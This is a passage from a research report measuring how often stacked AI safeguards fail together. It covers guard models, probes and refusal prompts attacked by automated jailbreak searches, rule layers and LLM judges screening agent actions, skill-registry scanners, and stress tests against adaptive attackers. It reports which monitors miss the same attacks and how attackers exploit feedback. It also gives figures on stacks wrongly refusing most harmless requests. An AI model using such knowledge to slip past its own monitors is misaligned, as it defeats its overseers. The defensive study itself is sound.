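| Guard model | Classifies both the prompt and the response | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard model gave much protection against the genetic search. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards left the success rate within the margin of error for the unprotected model (69% to 79%).

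### The repeat-run control

Separate attacks on two safeguards may succeed on the same requests simply because those requests are easy. To allow for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search three times on Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded. The correlations (φ) between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.620. The correlation for a pair of safeguards has to exceed this level to be evidence about the safeguards themselves.

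No pair of defences clearly showed a shared weakness. The 15 pairs that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five of these exceeded 0.620, but by at most 0.026, and the three control values differed from each other by up to 0.094. However, the 95% interval for a single pair was typically 0.34 wide, so the test could have missed a moderate shared weakness.

A correlation (φ) of 0.620 is still far from independence. If two runs each succeed on 74% of requests, both succeed on 67% of requests at this correlation, compared with 55% if the runs were independent.

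The difficulty of the requests explains most of this overlap on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for difficulty cut the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. On Llama 2, the correlation fell by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. Part of this difference may arise because difficulty was measured more crudely on Llama 2, where the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests.

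The control was also much less stable on Llama 2, so one pair of control runs is clearly too few. With two runs, the control was 0.504 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the first result. A third run lowered the average to 0.304, and eight pairs of safeguards then exceeded it, though none by more than the spread between the control runs.

Noisy grading is unlikely to have produced the main result. When the automated grader assessed the same responses twice, its two sets of verdicts correlated at 0.926, so most of the variation between runs came from the attack. One researcher also labelled 618 responses by hand, mostly difficult cases, and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with the automated graders' 402. Using the human labels lowered the control to 0.594 and left none of the 15 pairs above it.

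The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations (φ) of 0.01 to 0.11. These low values are weak evidence of diversity, because φ can't be large when one safeguard misses 3% of attacks and the other misses over 70%. For the guard model and the likelihood filter, the observed φ was 0.11, the highest value possible. In all three runs, every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter. But there were only nine such successes, and the filter is so weak that this would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

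### Giving every safeguard the same prompts

The figures so far compare safeguards by request, because each safeguard faced prompts tuned against it. To test whether safeguards miss the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed took the 800 final prompts from all eight searches on Vicuna and ran every safeguard and the unprotected model on all of them.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | φ with the unprotected model | Attacks that succeed |
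|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.00 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.00 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 0.98 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.94 | 71.1% |
| Refusal prompt | 0 | 0.65 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.44 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.07 | 1.4% |

Four of the seven safeguards returned the unprotected model's answer to nearly every prompt: the likelihood filter, the token-anomaly filter, the early-layer probe and the middle-layer probe. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe correlate perfectly, but only because neither had any effect.

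The refusal prompt and the aggregator are more informative, since both change the model's answers. If they failed independently, both would miss 41% of jailbreak prompts. Their failures are correlated (φ is about 0.4), which raises the joint miss rate to about 50%. Most of the increase arises because about a quarter of the prompts tend not to work, whether or not there is a safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this test only once on each model, so it has no repeat-run control of its own. The responses were also unusually hard to grade. Two automated graders from different developers agreed on only 66% of sampled responses.

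The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 prompts that the genetic search had tuned against it. The early-layer probe seems to respond largely to subject matter, since it distinguished two harmless collections of text from each other better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

A safeguard can also block many prompts without preventing many jailbreaks. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, yet its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.520, so many of those prompts would have worked.

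### Attacking the assembled stacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked six stacks end to end on Vicuna with the genetic search. The prediction in the table is the share of requests that succeeded against every layer when the search attacked each layer separately.

| Stack | Best single layer | Predicted from separate attacks | Assembled stack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
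| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its better member alone. All six layers together let through 57% of attacks (51% to 62%), compared with 65% (59% to 70%) for the aggregator alone, although the intervals overlap slightly. A developer who multiplied the six separate attack success rates would have expected 14%. Adding all six layers to the guard model cut the number of successful attacks from nine to seven in 300 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance.

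In all five stacks without the guard model, more attacks got through than the separate tests predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the layers, but the randomness of the search could account for much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, but only 67% of requests succeed in both. This gap of seven percentage points occurs with no safeguard present, and the gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points. The prediction for six layers counts only requests that succeed in six separate searches, so bad luck lowers it further. Separate attacks are a poor way to predict how a stack will perform, but these gaps don't show that the layers weaken one another.

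The six-layer stack on Llama 2 let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The refusal prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the other five layers brought no measurable benefit. With the guard model included, none of 300 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, or nearer 3% if repeated attempts on the same request add little information.

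### The cost in false refusals

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately on Vicuna. For 60% of the 100 harmless requests, at least one safeguard refused. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81%. The overlap should therefore have helped users by reducing the share of harmless requests refused.

The assembled stack refused 83% of the requests, including 23 that no safeguard refused by itself. Randomness in the attack can't explain those 23 refusals, since the requests involved no search and the result was the same in all three repeats. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to the refusal prompt and the aggregator, which change how the model responds and may together cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398 (99.5%), compared with the 90% predicted from the separate tests.

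These requests are harder to classify than ordinary traffic because they were designed to look suspicious. The researchers set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but at that setting the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the first set. Developers who calibrate a safeguard on one kind of text can't assume its false refusal rate will be the same on another.

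The overlap in refusals is also a reason for caution about methods that assume independence. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) proposes a defence in which detectors at several layers of one network vote on whether to block an input. Its proof that false alarms become exponentially rarer as layers are added assumes that the detectors' votes are independent. If several detectors tend to flag the same harmless text, false alarms could be much more common than the proof implies.

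### The best safeguard depends on the attack

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard model's miss rate was 3% under the genetic search and 19% under the attacker model, although the attacker model tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. Of the attempts that got past the guard model, 55 succeeded only with the attacker model, six only with the genetic search and three with both.

The refusal prompt, by contrast, made no difference to the genetic search but cut the attacker model's success rate from 22% to 7%, the best result of the seven. With the guard model the rate was 19%, barely better than with no safeguard. This comparison is a little unfair to the guard model, because each search against a safeguard continued from the prompts found against the unprotected model and so had more time. Even so, a developer who had tested only the genetic search would have kept the guard model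 and dropped the refusal prompt.

The conclusion about pairs was more robust. With the attacker model, only one of the 15 pairs exceeded the repeat-run control of 0.296, by 0.030. Difficulty accounted for 48% of the correlation.

Other guard models also perform much worse on unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% on public benchmark prompts to 34% on 145 newly written ones. If several guard models were trained on the same public benchmarks, new prompts could make them all fail at once. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found that encoded prompts were hard for guard models in general.

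### Two guard models on five classes of attack

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences alone and in combination. The results include two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, that both check the model's responses, so we can compare their measured joint miss rate with the rate expected if they failed independently.

Some attacks fail even without a guard, so the prediction must start from those that work on the unprotected model. In the second row below, 79.3% of attacks work on unprotected Vicuna. Llama Guard misses 10.1% of these and WildGuard misses 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both guards would miss 1.06% of the working attacks, or 0.84% of all attacks. The white-box attacks use prompts developed with full access to another model.

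| Class of attack | No guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White-box transfer, first | 83.3% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.11% | 0.73% |
| White-box transfer, second | 79.3% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 0.84% | 4.3% |
| Output-style template | 74.2% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.08% | 0.60% |
| Disguise template | 51.7% | 35.3% | 15.5% | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| Attacker model | 59.8% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 3.8% |

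The two guards can look strongly dependent or almost independent, depending on the attack. The joint miss rate is five to eight times the prediction for the two white-box attacks and the output-style template, but close to the prediction for the disguise template and the attacker model. Among working attacks, the correlation between the guards' misses is about 0.48 for the second white-box attack and 0.02 for the attacker model.

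Some of the apparent dependence could come from grading errors, since a harmless response that the automated judge labels harmful is counted as a joint miss. The judge agreed with people on 90% of a sample of responses from protected models, so such errors could matter when the joint miss rate is below 5%. The counts are also small. The 0.60% rate for the output-style template comes from three successes in 500 attempts.

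The figure for the attacker model may hide some dependence. A request counts as a success if any of 20 variants gets through. Two guards with independent misses would often miss different variants of the same request, so the joint rate should be lower than the prediction in the table, not equal to it. The same effect can make two weak filters useful together. Two input filters that did not reduce this attack's success rate separately (64% and 63%, compared with 60% without either) cut it to 43% together, probably because they blocked different variants.

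Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models, so the attacks did not adapt to the guards. In their results, two input guards together blocked every attempt of the first white-box attack, but 3% of requests succeeded against the same two guards combined with two output guards. Adding a filter can't let more attacks through, so something else must have differed between the runs, and small differences elsewhere in the data deserve little weight.

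For systems where security matters most, they recommend combining two input guards, an added safety instruction and three output guards. On GPT-5.4-mini, this combination stopped every attack that had worked without it, and on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it reduced attack success rates by 96% on average. It rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a far smaller share than the seven-layer stack refused. Stacking safeguards therefore needn't lead to refusal rates of 83%, although the two studies used different prompts and models. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025), most combinations also improved safety, but several made the model answer fewer requests.

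### What developers have measured

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared a probe with two external classifiers, which are separate models that judge the exchange. They used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak a model. Although all three were trained on much the same data, the probe's scores were less correlated with the better external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the better external classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two external classifiers.

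This suggests that a probe and a text classifier make a better pair than two text classifiers. But the correlation covers the whole range of scores, not just those of the attacks that look most innocent. The researchers also chose the weights for each average on the test data, although equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and its partner. Averaging also differs from stacking, because a very low score from one classifier can cancel out a high score from the other.

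In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes and language models that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Of the 16 classifiers, 15 missed a larger share of prompts from automated red teaming than of plain attacks. The exception wrongly flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

A shared weakness of this kind makes classifiers fail together even if their misses are independent within each class of attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of plain attacks and 20.7% of the red-teaming prompts, while the researchers' selected probe missed 8.6% and 42.5%. If their misses were independent within each class, both would miss 4.8% of attacks in an equal mixture of the two classes. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives only 3.7%.

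Kramár and colleagues also let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Weighted by importance, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, so Gemini must have corrected some of the probe's mistakes, though the error bars were wide. Neither developer reports how often both of its classifiers miss the same attack.

Anthropic did test its complete system. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An earlier system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, almost four times the rate. Because the new system's rate is estimated from a single vulnerability, its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, and includes the earlier system's rate of 0.019.

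## How far do checks on AI agents' actions fail together?

Yang tested whether a layer of fixed text rules misses different agent actions than language models acting as judges do. The two largely missed different actions, although the evidence is weaker for kinds of action that the rules don't target.

The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands and database queries. 560 of them were labeled "block", and all the miss rates below are for those 560. The actions came from three collections. Yang had tuned the rules on the first and patched them on the second, and the third covers areas outside the default rules.

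Every layer assessed every action. The layers were the rules and four judges: GPT-5.5 and the Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The judges saw each action's text and parameters but not its written description, because the description often named the threat. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, missed five harmful actions in the third collection when it didn't see the descriptions and none when it did.

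Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, so the results don't show how the stack would perform against an attacker who knows the rules.

### Two judges compared with rules and a judge

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, and the rules missed 75. An action counts as caught if the layer referred it to a human.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
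|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 6.2 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 7.9 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |

Opus missed 49% of the harmful actions that Haiku missed, while the rules missed only 12% of the harmful actions that Opus missed. The rules are slightly less accurate than Haiku, but pairing them with Opus lets through about a quarter as many harmful actions as pairing Haiku with Opus. The 95% intervals for the joint miss rates do not overlap (3.5% to 7.4% for Opus with Haiku, and 0.5% to 2.6% for Opus with the rules).

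### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. If n independent layers each miss a share g of harmful actions, they all miss gⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

**n_mult = ln P_joint / ln g.**

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054 and the joint miss rate is 0.0518, so

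n_mult = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 2.96 / 2.25 = 1.32.

The two judges are therefore equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. The rules and Opus are equivalent to 2.06 layers, slightly more than two, because they fail together a little less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The lowest possible value, or floor, depends on how unequal the miss rates are. Since the joint miss rate can't exceed the smallest single rate,

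n_mult ≥ ln p_min / ln g.

This floor is 1 when the miss rates are equal and higher when they differ. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Pairs of this blocklist and a judge scored between 1.91 and 1.97, which looks like near-independence, but their floors were between 1.83 and 1.88. They would have scored almost as high even if the blocklist had caught nothing that the judge missed.

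The next table counts referrals to a human as misses:

| Stack | Floor | Equivalent layers | Joint misses out of 560 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two Claude judges | 1.05–1.15 | 1.22–1.32 | 35–53 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.02–1.17 | 1.34–1.44 | 27–32 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.01–1.09 | 1.86–2.09 | 7–14 |
| All four judges | 1.13 | 1.65 | 19 |
| Rules and all four judges | 1.14 | 2.77 | 2 |

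One harmful action in 29 got past all four judges, compared with about one in 3,600 if the judges had failed independently. The rules stopped 17 of the 19 actions that got past all four judges. The value of 2.77 is very uncertain because it is based on the two actions that both the judges and the rules missed.

For two layers with equal miss rates, n_mult equals 2/(1 + χ-bar), so it contains the same information as χ-bar and also depends on how strict the layers are. With the t copula from the earlier comparison, n_mult falls from 1.42 when each layer misses 10% to 1.19 when each misses 0.1%. A value measured on layers that miss about 10% may therefore not hold for much stricter ones.

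### Changing the vendor or the version

Judges from different companies were barely more independent than judges from the same one. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model scored slightly higher than pairs of Claude models, but the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older test with no record of the model version or settings. The DeepSeek judge, for which Yang kept full records, scored between 1.26 and 1.34 with the other four judges. It scored lowest with GPT-5.5, although the two models come from different companies and Yang collected their verdicts separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that models from different providers share errors on ordinary questions.

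All of Yang's judges were general-purpose chat models, so a more specialised judge might do better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compared how language models and two "decision models", a different kind of judge, scored work against a rubric. Errors were correlated across the two kinds, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study did not test decisions about agents' actions.

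Miss rates changed much more between model versions than dependence did. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged four. The dependence scores were still between 1.20 and 1.37 for pairs of judges, and between 1.88 and 2.18 for the rules paired with one judge.

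Developers may not know which model version they have tested. In the main test, Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang had sent to Opus 5. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call.

### A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to its value

Yang measured what a layer adds by counting the harmful actions it caught after three judges had let them through. The table adds up the results for all four ways to choose three judges from four, so one action can count more than once. Referrals again count as misses.

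| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Additional catches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extension for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the average judge are about equally accurate, but the rules add four times as many catches to the stack. The extension cut the rules' miss rate by 20% but made the stack no safer, because the three judges already caught every action it newly stopped. A developer who tested only the rules would have wrongly reported a clear improvement in safety.

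The extension also lowered n_mult. In the third collection, it fell from 1.76 to 1.56 for the rules and Haiku, although the number of joint misses stayed at seven. Because the rules alone had fewer misses, independence would predict fewer joint misses, so the same seven indicate more dependence. Safety should be judged by the joint miss rate, since n_mult can fall without a stack becoming less safe.

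This result comes from one extension to the rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, nearly all in one collection. It is enough to show that a layer's accuracy can be misleading, but other improvements to the rules might well stop actions that the judges miss.

The rules' independence also means that adding them to a judge adds nearly all their false alarms. Of 246 harmless actions in the second and third collections, the rules wrongly flagged 17, and each of the four main judges wrongly flagged at most one of those 17.

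### When does an escalation count as a catch?

A layer can allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or refer it for review. A referral goes to a human or a second policy, according to Yang's *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes the software behind the rule layer. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other layers each referred between two and 17. GPT-5.5's miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses.

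Counting referrals as misses rather than catches has an even larger effect on joint misses. For GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, the pair used earlier to compare measures of dependence, the number of actions that both models missed rises from five to 32, or 5.7%, and φ rises from 0.15 to 0.33. The true joint miss rate depends on the reviewers. If they stopped 80% of the harmful actions referred to them, about ten in total would get through, or 1.9%.

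Yang lists five conclusions that reversed when referrals counted as catches, though some are changes of degree:

| Question | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is GPT-5.5? | The most accurate judge | Similar to the others |
| How strongly do its misses correlate with other judges' misses? | φ of 0.15–0.25 | φ of at least 0.33 |
| How often do rules and a judge significantly beat two judges? | 6 of 12 comparisons | 12 of 12 |
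| How many actions does GPT-5.5 catch that the Claude judges all miss? | 21 | 13 |
| How do its pairs with Claude judges score? | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

Every change made GPT-5.5 look better when referrals counted as catches. The AgentTrust software also returns "review" whenever it can't reach a judge, so with that scoring, a judge that was offline throughout a test would have a miss rate of zero.

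A referral helps only if someone acts on it. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48.3% to 10.8% when the system stopped an agent after a warning instead of only logging the warning. The remaining successes all came from models with downloadable weights, whose warnings never triggered a stop. Unless developers have measured how reviewers handle referrals, they should report joint miss rates both with referrals counted as catches and with referrals counted as misses.

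### How independent are the rules?

The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in the third collection, so they can't add much protection there, however independent they are. In the second collection, the rules and a judge significantly outperformed two judges in all 12 comparisons, but in the third they were ahead in only one. Yang withdrew the general claim that pairing rules with a judge is better.

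Combining the collections also makes the rules and the Claude judges look more independent than they are within each collection. Most of the rules' misses fall in the third collection, where each judge missed at most four of 87 harmful actions when referrals counted as catches. In the combined data, this difference between collections offsets a tendency to fail together within them. The rules and Opus had seven joint misses. The combined data predict 7.9 if the two were independent, but the published figures imply only about four if they were independent within each collection. The odds ratios for the rules and each judge range from 0.7 to 2.2 on the combined data, and from 1.7 to 4.0 after adjusting for the collection. None of the adjusted ratios differs significantly from 1, so they could be due to chance, but all are above 1, which suggests dependence.

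The equivalence tests described earlier were inconclusive mainly because there were so few joint misses. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.31 to 10, which is compatible with anything from a useful tendency to miss different actions to a strong tendency to miss the same ones.

Yang also ran the layers on 558 risky code snippets that another team had collected. The rules missed 431, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. The rules paired with a judge scored only about halfway from their floor to independence, and pairs of judges scored 11% to 19% of the way. Adding the rules to a judge still gave more independent protection than adding another judge, but much less than the main test suggested.

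It is also unclear why the judges fail together. To estimate how much of the excess came from difficulty, Yang rated each action by how many of the layers outside the pair missed it. When the rating used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% or 62% of the excess, depending on how referrals were counted. When it also used the rules, the share fell to 32% or 48%, because the rules' misses give little information about which actions are hard for a judge. The unexplained part could come from a shared blind spot or from a poor measure of difficulty. Disguised commands don't seem to be the explanation, since the judges failed together less often on them than on other harmful actions.

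### Rules and models that check agent skills

Several other studies compare rule-based and model-based checks on agent skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads to perform a task. Public registries scan these skills for dangers before users install them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills: a rule-based scanner, the antivirus service VirusTotal, and SkillSpector, which combines rules with a language model. In every pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

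The low overlap between scanners could mean that they catch different dangers, or that most of their flags are false alarms. Measuring joint misses requires knowing which skills are actually harmful, and Koc and colleagues had only automated labels to check against.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) provides human labels for a sample from the same registry. Two annotators assessed 180 skills, chosen to represent a pool of 276. Of the skills they thought needed review, a language-model scanner missed 39%, a rule-based scanner 78% and VirusTotal 75%. If these misses were independent, 23% of those skills would get past all three scanners. The published rates imply that about 35% did.

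Together, the rules and VirusTotal caught only about 10% of what the language model missed, compared with the 41% expected under independence. The three scanners come to about 2.1 equivalent layers, but their floor is 1.9. The sample is small, and the annotators flagged concerns, such as privacy risks, that antivirus software isn't designed to find. Even so, the result shows that scanners using different methods can still miss the same problems.

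Rules are especially likely to miss harmful instructions written in plain language. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested a Cisco scanner on 886 malicious agent skills. Its rules alone missed 566. Adding a language model reduced the misses to between 43 and 105, depending on the model. In one collection where the attacks were written mainly in plain language, the rules caught 7.5% and the combination caught up to 96.8%. The study doesn't report the language models' miss rates without the rules, so we can't tell from it whether the two parts fail independently.

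How much protection combined checks give also depends on how they are connected. In Cisco's scanner, the language model can add warnings but can't remove those raised by the rules. In SkillSpector, a language model reviews the warnings and can dismiss them, so a harmful skill can get through even after the rules have caught it. Across tests with three language models, such dismissals caused 109 of SkillSpector's 454 misses.

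Whether checks fail together can depend more on the information they read than on the models they use. In Zanolini's tests of monitors that approve payments, two monitors' joint failures had a rank correlation of 0.70 with whether they read the same source and 0.01 with whether they used the same family of models. With twelve language-model monitors, no approval rule could both stop every fraud and approve every correct payment under all the attacks tested. Adding a monitor that used fixed rules to compare payment details with company records made this possible.

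## How can a stack be stress tested against attackers who adapt?

Real attackers adapt, unlike the fixed actions in Yang's tests, and this is a serious objection to relying on measured correlations. A correlation shows how often safeguards fail together on inputs already collected, but an attacker can search for others. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of 10,000 test attacks, and one attack gets past both. The joint miss rate is only 0.01%, but an attacker who finds that one attack can send it repeatedly until the developer notices. This attacker cares only whether such an input exists and how much work it takes to find. Researchers have already defeated layered defences one stage at a time.

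A joint miss rate is incomplete without a description of the attacker: what they know about the safeguards, how many attempts they can make and what the system lets them see. Testers take on that attacker's role and try to get past the full stack. A more skilled attacker may get through more often than the testers did, so the measured rate is closer to a minimum than to a guaranteed maximum.

### Probabilities for deliberate attacks

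Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and its owner is uncertain about who will attack, how and when. They were answering engineers who held that probabilities don't apply because attackers know what they are doing. They accept one important difference from accidental failures, which is that attackers who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. The time until the first successful intrusion is therefore worth measuring separately. For a stack of safeguards, the equivalent is the number of attempts before any prompt gets past every layer.

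They also consider the claim that anyone who can defeat one defence can defeat two copies of it just as easily. Their example is the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system, which are meant to keep it working as long as one of them survives. Whether the extra servers help depends on the attack:

| Attack | Effort compared with attacking one server |
|---|---|
| Physically attack all the sites | Close to 13 times |
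| Guess a different password for each server | 13 times |
| Exploit a software defect that all the servers share | Hardly any more |
| Corrupt one server in a way that subverts the rest | The same |

The password example also depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose a system has three passwords, each with 1,000 possible values. If it confirms each password separately, an attacker needs about 500 guesses for each, or 1,500 in total. If it reports only whether all three are correct, there are a billion combinations, and the attacker needs about 500 million guesses. A developer who tells users which safeguard blocked a prompt may therefore lose much of the benefit of having several.

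### Choosing layers by class of attack

Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. Most designers of their time took a weaker approach, using different software in each layer and hoping that its unknown flaws would differ too.

Tailoring requires a miss rate for each class of attack. For two detectors A and B, write Q_A|i and Q_B|i for their miss rates on class i. Then

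**P(both miss) = Σ P(class i) · (Q_A|i · Q_B|i + Cov_i) ≤ Σ P(class i) · min(Q_A|i, Q_B|i).**

Cov_i is the covariance between the two detectors' chances of missing an attack, within class i. It is zero if at least one detector is equally likely to miss every attack in the class. The upper limit on the right doesn't need that assumption. It applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding limit to each class separately, which can make it much tighter, as in this invented example:

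| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A misses | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| B misses | 25% | 4% | 14.5% |
| Both miss, at most | 2% | 4% | 3% |

A developer who knew only the averages could guarantee a joint miss rate of no more than 14.5%. Knowing the rates by class lowers this upper bound to 3%.

But attackers control the mixture and can send only the class that works best. The limit then rises from 3% to 4%, the highest value for any single class in the last row. The 4% limit is better to report because it holds for every mixture of the two classes. Averaging can hide a large difference between classes, as it would for the guard model that did much worse under a second class of attack.

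### Checking the estimate itself

Estimates also go out of date, and people use them for purposes they don't fit. Banks call this model risk. From 2011, the main US guidance on it was the Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued its replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on April 17, 2026.

Much of the new guidance would also apply to estimating a joint miss rate. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. For safeguards, this could be a team that isn't responsible for meeting the release schedule, reruns the test and can delay a launch. The guidance also recommends documenting a model's assumptions, and Donnelly and Embrechts argue that researchers have a duty to explain those assumptions forcefully to the people who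 use their models. For a stack, the documentation would include the attacks used, the version of each layer and whether referrals to a human counted as catches.

Banks should also compare a model's output with actual outcomes. This is harder for safeguards because a missed attack looks like ordinary traffic, but testers can send known attacks through the live system. If the estimated joint miss rate is 0.4%, 2,000 such attacks a month should produce about eight successes. If the rate were still 0.4%, 19 or more successes would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 1,000.

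The guidance warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk. For example, a joint miss rate measured on chat messages shouldn't be used to approve an agent with access to a database. Banks should assess the risk of all their models together, since models that share assumptions, data or methods can fail at the same time. They should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

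The guidance is voluntary, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following it. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, and rule-based software that has no statistical theory behind it. It therefore probably doesn't cover a bank's guard model or its list of forbidden text patterns. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to the accounting firm KPMG.

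### Stress tests

A stress test calculates the losses under much worse conditions. One way to worsen conditions is to raise the correlation between safeguards. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and follow a Gaussian copula with a ρ of 0.5, their joint miss rate is 3.2%. Raising ρ to 0.8 increases it to 5.6%. The joint miss rate can't exceed 10% at any correlation, because each safeguard misses only 10% of attacks.

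Changing the input conditions can increase joint misses far more than changing the correlation. In the one-factor model, when the shared factor, Z, is two standard deviations below average, each safeguard misses 57% of inputs and 33% get past both. Attackers look for these inputs, so a developer who stresses only the correlation will underestimate what attackers can achieve.

Bank supervisors generally test banks against worse economic conditions. In its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment would rise to 10% and that prices would fall by 30% for houses, 39% for commercial property and 58% for shares. It estimated that 32 large banks would lose almost $708 billion between them. Their main capital ratio, which compares the capital available to absorb losses with the riskiness of their assets, would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. Every bank stayed above the required minimum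 of 4.5%.

A stress test that applies the same recession to every bank captures one source of joint failure, but it omits the harm that failing banks do to one another. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, gives this omission as a reason for using cautious assumptions elsewhere in the test. He was objecting to a plan to publish the test's models and invite comments on them every year. He expected banks to buy assets whose risk the models underestimate and to make their balance sheets look safer at test time. They might also neglect their own risk models, creating a "model monoculture" in which everyone has the same blind spots.

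Another governor, Christopher Waller (2025), argued in a statement with the same title that disclosure would make the test fairer and bring in feedback that would improve the models. The board adopted the changes in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It is too early to know whether banks will game the new test.

Developers of safeguards face a similar choice. Outsiders can criticise a published set of attacks, but developers can also train the layers on it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some of the attacks, and to keep the rest from anyone who works on the layers.

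### A test that two companies passed until they failed

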